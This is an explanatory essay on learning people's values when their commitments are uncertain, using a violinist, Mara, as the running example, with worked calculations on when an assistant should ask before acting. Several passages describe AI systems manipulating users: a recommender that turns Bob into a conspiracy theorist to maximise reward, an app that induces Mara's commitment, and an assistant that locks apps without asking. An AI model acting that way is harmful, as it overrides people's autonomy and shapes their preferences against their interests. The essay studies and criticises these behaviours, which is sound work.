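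We can easily exaggerate how often this happens, because people's answers also vary when they are tired or lack a relevant fact. If Mara wavers because she doesn't know whether her hand can handle six hours of playing a day, a specialist may be able to tell her, and her answers should then settle. If they keep changing after she has the facts and a good night's sleep, the question is more likely to be open. Carlsmith also accepts that different ways of reflecting might converge, though he sees no guarantee that they will.

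A person can be undecided about becoming a musician and still be firmly committed to working out what she wants. Gloor calls such aims "indirectly specified", because they describe a way of finding the goal instead of the goal itself. Suppose Mara gives up a secure job and spends a year finding out whether she wants to be a musician. Her sacrifice is evidence of how much she cares about the question. A learner that took it as evidence of a commitment to music would be assuming a decision she hasn't made yet.

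### Commitments that begin with a choice

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang discusses choices in which neither option is better than the other. Suppose Mara cannot rank a career in an orchestra above or below one as a music therapist. If the two were exactly equal, an extra 50 euros a month for the therapist would make that career better. But the extra money might well leave her as torn as before. Chang concludes that such options are comparable without being better, worse or equal, and calls them "on a par". She argues that a person can then commit to one of them, and that this commitment gives the person a new reason for it.

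On Chang's view, a commitment can create a reason only where the person's other reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can make a bad option good just by committing to it.

Chang contrasts committing to an option with drifting into it. Two versions of Mara might join the same orchestra on the same day, one because she has committed to that life and the other because that audition happened to come up first. Their choices would look the same to a learner until something went wrong, such as the orchestra cutting salaries. The committed player would then have a reason to stay that the drifter lacks.

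Other commitments take years to form. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who work to acquire a value they do not yet fully have. One example is a student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. At first she has to make herself listen, and may promise herself chocolate for getting to the end of a symphony. She is acting for the sake of something she only partly appreciates but expects to appreciate better later. Callard sees this as a kind of learning, different from simply deciding to value something.

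A learner could easily misjudge this student, because she looks like someone who likes chocolate and dislikes symphonies. That may accurately describe her present tastes, but it leaves out that she is trying to change them. Her progress would be a better clue. If she needed two pieces of chocolate in January, one in March and none in June, and chose longer and harder symphonies each time, the learner should expect her to value music more next year than any average of this year's choices would suggest.

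In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considered choices that a person cannot properly evaluate in advance, because the experience will teach her something she could not have learned otherwise and may also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. On her view, no interview beforehand could reveal how much a woman will value life with her child. Paul suggested that people facing such choices could decide by asking instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

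Richard Pettigrew offers a different answer in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post about his book of the same name. He wrote the book after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He also uses the example of emigration, because research by Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. Pettigrew proposes that someone facing such a choice should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves, and combine their values. Her present self makes the decision, but it should give some weight to the values of her future selves because they will live with the result. It may also need to give some weight to the values of past selves who made sacrifices for it.

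Suppose Mara is choosing between a conservatory and her present job. Today she rates a musician's life at 4 and her present life at 6. If she goes to the conservatory, she will come to rate a musician's life at 9. If she stays, her ratings will not change. Leaving her past selves aside, let w be the weight she gives to her future self and 1 − w the weight she gives to her present self. The options then score

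conservatory: 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

present job: 6(1 − w) + 6w = 6

so the conservatory wins if w is greater than 0.4. Pettigrew does not fix the value of w. He thinks that a person may give her present values somewhat more weight but must not ignore the others, which leaves a wide range of permissible weights. Even a learner that knew all of Mara's present and future ratings could therefore not work out a uniquely correct choice for her. (The calculation also assumes that a 9 from the future Mara means the same as a 9 from the present one, which would be very hard to check.)

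### When the system causes the commitment

An app that Mara uses every day could also change what she cares about. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences change. After making a choice, people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran also regard asking about someone's preferences as an intervention in them. If they are right, a learner's questions are most likely to change undecided people, whom it has most reason to question.

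Suppose a practice app guesses that Mara wants to be a musician. It shows her recitals by young professionals, praises her discipline, and asks every month how her preparations for the conservatory are going. A year later, she applies. The app may have made its own guess come true. Gloor suggests that whether someone forms a life goal may depend on whether the new identity is rewarding when she first tries it on. An app can reliably supply that reward.

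Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed this problem mathematically. In their model, a person's reward function depends on her "cognitive state", which includes everything that affects her evaluations, and a system's actions can change that state. One of their examples is a system that can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the moment, Bob would give −100 points to seeing them and 10 points to being left alone. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives 100 points to seeing more. Over three steps, the totals of his ratings at the time are

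doing nothing: 10 + 10 + 10 = 30

showing him conspiracy theories: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so a system that maximises this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It does not need to have changing him as a goal. If someone later examined his ratings, they would find a strong and consistent preference for conspiracy theories, and training the system again on his new preferences would only confirm it.

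A system that planned only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, because showing him conspiracy theories would earn a total of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. But Carroll and colleagues show that planning only a few steps ahead does not prevent every kind of influence. Clickbait, for instance, is rewarded within a single step, and a system has to plan further ahead to account for the resulting loss of users' trust.

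Judging outcomes by a person's original preferences does not prevent a system from influencing them either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would dislike the life. A system that maximised reward by the standards of his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he became. Similarly, even if a learner inferred Mara's wish to be a musician perfectly, an assistant could use it to push her into a life she would hate.

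Carroll and colleagues decide whether a system has influenced someone by comparing how her reward function develops with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. In principle, this distinguishes a commitment that Mara would have formed anyway from one she formed because of the app. The comparison doesn't settle whether the app's influence was bad, as their example of Diana shows. Diana is tired, scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. If it nudges her anyway, she works out, feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Her ratings have the same mathematical structure as Bob's, but many people would approve of nudging her and object to converting him, because the cases differ in ways the ratings don't capture.

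Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a chosen baseline, such as minimal interference or, in education, what a human tutor would have done. The proposal is a sketch, without experiments, and its formula can miss changes in undecided people because it compares average preferences. Suppose that without the app, Mara would keep rating the importance of music at 5 out of 10, and that with it she is equally likely to end up at 1 or 9. Her average rating is still 5, so the formula gives an influence of zero, even though the app changes her a great deal either way. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this change because it compares the probabilities of all the ways her reward function might develop.

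Nobody can observe the same Mara with and without the app, but its developer can compare groups. Suppose the developer randomly assigns violinists to two versions of a question about their plans, one neutral and one beginning "As a future musician". If 30% of the neutral group and 45% of the other group say they mean to be musicians, the leading words account for at least a third of the commitments in the second group (15 in every 45). The comparison cannot show which people would have answered differently given the other version.

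### Three versions of Mara

To tell a hidden commitment from an absent one, a learner can check whether a person's answers stay the same when the questions are reworded, what she does when a rare high-stakes choice depends on the commitment, and whether she reaches the same conclusion in separate reflections. Suppose three versions of Mara each practised on 24 of 30 evenings. One decided at 19 to be a musician. Another plays for pleasure and has not organised her life around music or anything else. The third has never worked out how much music should matter to her.

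| Sign | Decided at 19 | Plays for pleasure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interviewer rewords the question | She still says that she means to be a musician | She still says that she plays because she likes it, unless a flattering question tempts her to claim more | Her answer changes with the wording |
| She gets a well-paid job offer in a town with no orchestra | She probably refuses, or finds a way to keep training | She probably accepts if the rest of the job suits her | She could go either way, and her choice may settle the matter |
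| She reflects several times, months apart and with different prompts | She reaches the same conclusion for similar reasons | She reaches the same conclusion, that music is a pleasure and can stay one | She reaches different conclusions, or the same one for unrelated reasons |

Stable answers are a sign that a question is settled, but a person can give them with or without a commitment. The Mara who plays for pleasure may answer as consistently as the Mara who decided at 19, so a learner has to consider the content of her answers as well as their consistency.

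The job offer is good at separating these two but tells the learner little about the undecided Mara. Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for all three versions, and that the chance of refusing the job is 0.8 for the Mara who decided at 19, 0.2 for the one who plays for pleasure and 0.5 for the undecided one. After a refusal, the probabilities are

decided at 19: 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 53%

plays for pleasure: 0.2 / 1.5 ≈ 13%

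undecided: 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 33%

The refusal has made pleasure much less likely as the explanation, but the probability that she is undecided is still one in three.

Separate reflections help more with that. Suppose the probability that a reflection favours a life in music is 0.9 if Mara decided at 19, 0.5 if she is undecided and 0.1 if she plays for pleasure. If three independent reflections after the refusal all favour music, the probability that she decided at 19 rises to about 90%. If she just repeats her first conclusion, the three count as one, and the probability is only about 73%. Waiting several months between reflections makes such repetition less likely, but it also gives an undecided person time to make up her mind, so the later reflections may be about a commitment that did not exist during the earlier ones.

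### Cases the signs cannot separate

If the undecided Mara turns down the job and thinks of herself as a musician from then on, all three signs will soon match those of the Mara who decided at 19. Only evidence from before the offer could then distinguish the two. A learner would need that evidence to estimate how much a single choice can change people like her, but probably not to predict what she will do next week.

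Before the commitment has formed, someone like Callard's student may look just like a person who is undecided and will stay that way. Both give uncertain answers and make conflicting choices. A trend over many months could distinguish them, but people also give up partway, and a learner that observed only the first few months would have little evidence to tell them apart.

The signs also depend on events that may never happen. If Mara wrongly believes that she is a committed musician, she can still give stable answers and reach the same conclusion every time she reflects. Only a choice that required a sacrifice would expose the mistake, and many people never face one as clear as the job offer. Mara might instead say just as steadily that she plays because she likes it, then surprise everyone, including herself, by refusing the job. Until the offer came, a learner would have classed her commitment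 as absent. Questions about imaginary offers would not help in either case, because she would answer according to her mistaken view of herself.

A commitment that the app produced can pass all three tests. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he may defend his views however anyone words the question, give up friendships for them, and return to them whenever he reflects. Comparing groups of users can show that a system produces such changes, but usually not whether it produced a particular user's. Even if the developer knew that the app had caused Mara's commitment, someone would still have to judge whether it had helped her as a good teacher might or had taken advantage of her indecision. That judgment depends on what the app did and whether she could have resisted it, and her present devotion to music isn't evidence of either.

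## Acting when choices and commitments disagree

Suppose Mara's record has reversed, and last month she watched videos on 24 evenings and practised on six. A learner that applies the Boltzmann rule with β at 1 now scores videos 1.39 points above practice. She still says she means to be a musician. Her assistant arranges her home screen, sends her reminders and can block the video app. At seven this evening, it has to choose what to put at the top of the screen.

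### Her choices or her word

The simplest policy is to follow Mara's choices and show her videos. She knows much better than the assistant how tired she is after work, and the policy doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion of videos. If she is losing interest in the violin and hasn't admitted it to anyone, how she spends her evenings may be the first sign, and an assistant that follows her choices will adapt within weeks.

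The policy of showing her what she chooses fails when her choices depend on what the assistant does. Suppose she watches videos on 24 evenings a month if they are at the top of the screen, but on only 12 if her practice schedule is there. The assistant can't use her choices to decide what to show, because she will mostly choose whatever it puts first. Experiments with recommender systems have also found that clicks are an uncertain guide to what people approve of.

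The assistant could instead follow her stated commitment by putting the practice schedule first and perhaps blocking videos for an hour. Her statement is about her life, not just tonight, and she made it when no video was distracting her. A friend who had heard her say it would probably ask how the violin was going.

But people can keep describing themselves in the old way for some time after they have changed, especially if the change feels like a failure. If Mara gave up on a career in the spring, an assistant that blocks her videos in the autumn is enforcing a plan she no longer has. The way the interviewer phrased the question may also have influenced her statement.

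### Choices that agree across settings

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a rule that a planner can use to judge what is better for someone whose choices conflict. They describe each choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the planner treats as irrelevant. Examples are the default option, how the options are presented, and the time of choosing. A person "unambiguously" chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. The planner relies on these comparisons and accepts that the rest are ambiguous.

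They suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the options by imagining that the person hands the decision to the planner. If the choice is between a red car and a green one, the colours are the same whoever chooses. But the description "chosen by Mara on the evening itself" no longer applies once the planner chooses for her, so the time of choosing is an ancillary condition.

Suppose that on Sundays Mara schedules practice for Thursday evening, then picks videos instead when the time comes. She has not unambiguously chosen either. Bernheim and Rangel discuss reversals of this kind. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from the temptation. Others would trust the later one because they think people consider a reward too abstractly beforehand and only properly appreciate it in the moment. Her choices can't show which view is right, but they may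 still show how she ranks other options. If she picks her favourite comedian over random clips both on Sunday mornings and late at night, the assistant can put the comedian first.

The rule has two attractive properties. Its strict comparisons never run in a circle, however erratic the person is. And among rules that never overrule a person's choices, no other settles more comparisons. The price is that it settles very little about distant goals. Suppose Mara gives everything after today 95% of its full weight and otherwise hardly discounts the future. A film tonight is worth 1 point. From today's point of view, a recital only has to be worth about 1.05 points to beat it, whether the recital is next week or next year. To choose the recital unambiguously, however, she would have to prefer it under every possible sequence of decisions, including sequences that bring a new temptation each day.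 Bernheim and Rangel prove that the recital's value then shrinks by 5% for every day of delay, so it must be worth more than

10 days away: 1 / 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 points

30 days away: 1 / 0.95³⁰ ≈ 4.7 points

a year away: 1 / 0.95³⁶⁵ ≈ 135 million points

They acknowledge that when periods are as short as a day, the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement. A career in music is much more like retirement in this respect.

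They therefore allow an analyst to "prune" the record by dropping choices that are a poor guide to welfare, such as those made in settings that confuse or manipulate the person, and they want explicit reasons for each deletion. The remaining record favors Mara's Sunday plans if the designer drops what she chooses while the next video is counting down, but it favors videos if the designer drops what she chooses days in advance. The rule's main contribution is to make the designer say openly that the pruning decides the case.

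### The search for a wiser Mara

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise a wider family of proposals, which they follow Hausman in calling preference purification. A purifier treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control, and tries to give her that. A purifier might conclude that Mara's videos are a lapse and that she really prefers music.

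They object that this pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no support in psychology for such an agent. They describe an experiment in which workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often. Being hungry today is no reason to want chocolate next week, but we still can't tell from that whether choosing the chocolate or choosing the apple is the mistake.

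They also imagine Joe, who takes cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if Joe had the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and complete knowledge of the pleasures of cake and the benefits of fruit, the facts might not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error in taking whichever is in front. He could force himself to adopt a fixed ranking, but an arbitrary ranking would hardly be one the ordinary Joe had held all along without knowing it. Similarly, perfect self-control would let Mara do whatever she decided, but it would not determine how she should weigh an amusing evening against a slightly better audition.

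Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. Households often pay too much for energy because the tariffs are complicated, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less for the same thing. If Mara is paying for the same video service twice, her assistant should tell her.

Mara's case falls between the tariffs and the cake. Unlike Joe, who never said that he meant to live on fruit, she has announced an aim and is acting against it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea behind purification by appealing to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how she reasons). Mara intends to be a musician and presumably believes that this takes practice, yet she does not practise. We can see this mismatch without imagining a wiser self inside her. But she could remove it by giving up either the videos or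 the ambition, and consistency alone does not favour either.

Infante and colleagues recommend "regularisation" for people who still need a consistent model. For example, a doctor deciding for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers, and may adjust them until they fit a usable model. This is reasonable as long as the doctor does not claim to have discovered what the patient truly prefers. A designer could likewise treat Mara's reward function as a working summary of conflicting evidence. An assistant would then have a weaker justification for overriding her, because it could not claim to be following her true preferences.

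### Paternalism and the order of the menu

Calling a choice a "mistake" can hide paternalism. When a parent limits a two-year-old's chocolate, the child wants the chocolate and would enjoy it. The parent overrules that wish for the child's own good, not because the child has reasoned badly. Infante and colleagues use this example to show why purification is so appealing to policy-makers. If Mara's evening of videos is a mistake, blocking the app looks like helping her do what she wants, but otherwise the assistant is overruling an adult's wishes as the parent overrules the child's.

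Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whose 2010 article Infante and colleagues discuss, argue that some well-meant interventions reduce a person's autonomy, meaning her control over her own evaluations and choices. Rational persuasion respects this control, but exploiting flaws in her decision-making diminishes it, even if she benefits. By this standard, the assistant may tell Mara that she practised six times last month. Quietly moving the video app to a screen she rarely opens would be worse, even though it would hinder her much less than a lock.

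The best-known reply comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who also used the example of a cafeteria. The director has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what people take, so the director cannot just give customers what they would have chosen anyway. Sunstein and Thaler concluded that paternalism is unavoidable. The assistant is in the same position. If it puts videos first because Mara clicks on them, it favors her wish to relax on Thursday over the plans she made on Sunday, so it is not neutral even if this is described as "respecting her choices".

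The reply refutes the claim that serving impulses is neutral, but it doesn't show that the assistant must arrange the screen by its own view of what is good for her. The assistant could let her set the order herself, or vary it from day to day. The reply also gives little support for locking apps, since a screen she can rearrange in two seconds leaves her much freer than an app she cannot open.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches that infer a person's welfare from a ranking that stays the same across contexts from those that defer to her as a consumer. If Mara's choices change with the context, a designer cannot fully do both. Sugden would defer to her. His "opportunity criterion" is a way to respect people's choices without asking what preferences lie behind them, and he and his colleagues argue that people who know their choices vary with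 the setting might still want those choices respected. Many people probably would. But if Mara asks on Sunday for a lock on the video app, respecting that choice means limiting what she can choose on Thursday.

### The task at hand

A designer could avoid some of this dispute by giving the assistant a smaller job. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano describes two extremes. An ambitious learner tries to work out a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. It may spend months or years acting in ways she never would, if it judges that this better achieves what she really wants. A narrow learner picks up the aims behind what she is doing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct what she would recognise as errors, but it does not replace her short-term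 aims with very different ones to serve her long-term values.

Christiano sees the narrow approach as more tractable. He doubts that there is always a single "what I want" to learn. One of his examples is the distinction between activities people really want to pursue and those they merely enjoy in the moment, which is very close to the question about Mara's evenings.

A narrow assistant finds Mara something funny when she asks for it. If she asked for twenty minutes of comedy and it is now midnight, the assistant can point out the time. But it could do its job well on all 24 evenings and leave her no readier for an audition than she was a month ago. It had nothing to correct, because she would not have recognised any of her requests as a mistake at the time.

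The narrow approach can do more than this suggests. People also have aims such as understanding what they want, and Christiano thinks a narrow learner could help with those. He also suggests that people could use this help to make sophisticated long-term plans of their own. Mara could ask the assistant to help her think about her future, or to prepare her for an audition in June. If she asks for help with the audition, though, practice becomes part of the task at hand too, and the assistant has to decide whether practice or tonight's comedy comes first. Christiano is unsure that anything short of the ambitious approach is enough in the long run, because capable machines will be able to make much better long-term plans than people can.

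### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical score for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They propose that an assistant that helps someone over many years should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, using what it learns about the person's preferences to inform how it does so.

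They argue, in part, that an assistant cannot use preferences to decide what to do when the preferences themselves change. If Mara drifted from music to videos without learning anything new, her present preferences are no better informed than her old ones. An assistant that serves her present preferences has a reason to influence them, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. If it combines them with her past and future preferences, it again faces Pettigrew's problem of how to set the weights. They add that developers already train assistants to meet standards of this kind, since the people who compare a chat assistant's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful.

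They suggest that, under the standards, a good assistant would not assume it knows for certain what a person wants, and would be careful about applying what it learned in one setting to another. When the person's options are hard to compare, it would help them make an informed choice while staying agnostic about which is best. It would recognise that their values can take priority over their immediate requests, and it would let those values change without manipulating or restricting them.

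An assistant that met these standards would not infer from Mara's evenings that she had given up music, and it would not try to keep her hooked on videos. But the standards conflict over what it should do tonight. It should bring up the violin if her values come before her requests, but perhaps let the violin go if she is free to change. A sensible human assistant would probably mention it once and take the answer seriously, whereas a coach would push harder and a librarian would say nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide which of these an assistant should resemble. In the meantime, the company that sells the assistant will decide, and some companies earn more when people watch more videos.

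### One decision in numbers

Asking Mara is the obvious compromise, but it interrupts her evening and her answer may be wrong. A calculation with invented numbers shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she stands by her commitment. It can block videos from seven to eight for the next month to protect her practice time, leave her alone, or ask first and follow her answer. Protecting the time scores 10 points if she stands by the commitment and −8 if she doesn't. Asking subtracts 1 point, and we assume for now that her answers are reliable.

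| | She stands by it (0.6) | She does not (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect her practice time | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Leave her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she answers | 9 | −1 | 5 |

Asking is best because it avoids the 40% chance of interfering against her wishes. If the assistant can't ask, it should protect her practice time whenever its credence that she wants this is above about 44%, the break-even point (10 × 0.444 ≈ 8 × 0.556).

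Now suppose that 30% of her answers are wrong, whichever way the truth lies. The assistant then misses some commitments and blocks some videos it should have left alone, and asking is worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 2.24

which is less than the 2.8 from protecting her time without a word. In general, if a fraction e of her answers is wrong, asking is worth 5 − 9.2e, and it stops beating protection when e reaches about 24%.

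The kind of error matters as well as the rate. In an earlier example, Mara had a 0.9 probability of claiming a commitment she had and a 0.3 probability of claiming one she lacked. With those figures, asking is worth 5.4 − 0.96 − 1 = 3.44, and the assistant should ask.

With the evenly spread errors, the less the assistant trusts what Mara says about herself, the stronger its case for acting without consulting her. This unpleasant result depends heavily on the −8, and an adult may mind much more than that figure implies when software locks her out of an app for no reason she accepts.

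| Value of unwanted interference | Protect | Leave alone | Ask, answers reliable | Ask, 30% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 2.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.24 |
| −12 | 1.2 | 0 | 5 | 1.76 |
| −20 | −2 | 0 | 5 | 0.8 |

If unwanted interference is worse than −10, asking her is better than protecting her time without asking, even if 30% of her answers are wrong. Beyond −15, protecting her time without asking is also worse than doing nothing. Asking, with the same error rate, is better than doing nothing until about −27. A designer who is unsure how much people resent interference therefore has a good reason to ask, even if people describe themselves rather badly.

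### What the sum leaves out

The calculation allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the penalty for interference. If successful protection were worth 30 points instead of 10, blocking the app without asking would score 14.8, against 10.64 for asking with 30% of answers wrong. But if Mara has a right to decide how she spends her evenings, a bigger benefit to her career does not transfer that right to her assistant. Increasing the 8-point penalty doesn't capture this, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. If Mara stands by her commitment, the calculation also gives the same score to a lock she asked for and one that nobody mentioned to her, though only the second takes a decision away from her.

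One could treat her right as a limit on what the assistant may do, and remove "protect without asking" from its options. The assistant would then choose only between asking and leaving her alone, and with the original figures it should ask, even at a 30% error rate. Emergencies may justify exceptions, but a month of videos isn't one.

The points also depend on an unstated choice about when to measure Mara's values. She may value a protected hour at 10 on Sunday and at −3 on Thursday, when she has just sat down. A designer who enters 10 has already chosen the Sunday value over the Thursday one, so the calculation cannot justify that choice. And if she has not decided how much music matters to her, the 0.6 is not yet a probability of anything definite.

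Blocking the app also prevents the assistant from seeing whether she would have chosen the videos, so it could keep a wrong credence for months. A visible reminder that she can dismiss lets the assistant keep seeing what she chooses. If the reminder is worth 4 points when she welcomes it and −1 when she doesn't, its expected value is 2, which is better than a lock if an unwanted lock is worse for her than −10.

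How the assistant asks will affect her answer too. It could tell her that she practised on six evenings last month, then offer to keep an hour free for the violin, leave her evenings as they are, or raise it another time. If she chooses the protected hour, the assistant should let her cancel it at any time and should ask her again after a month before renewing it.
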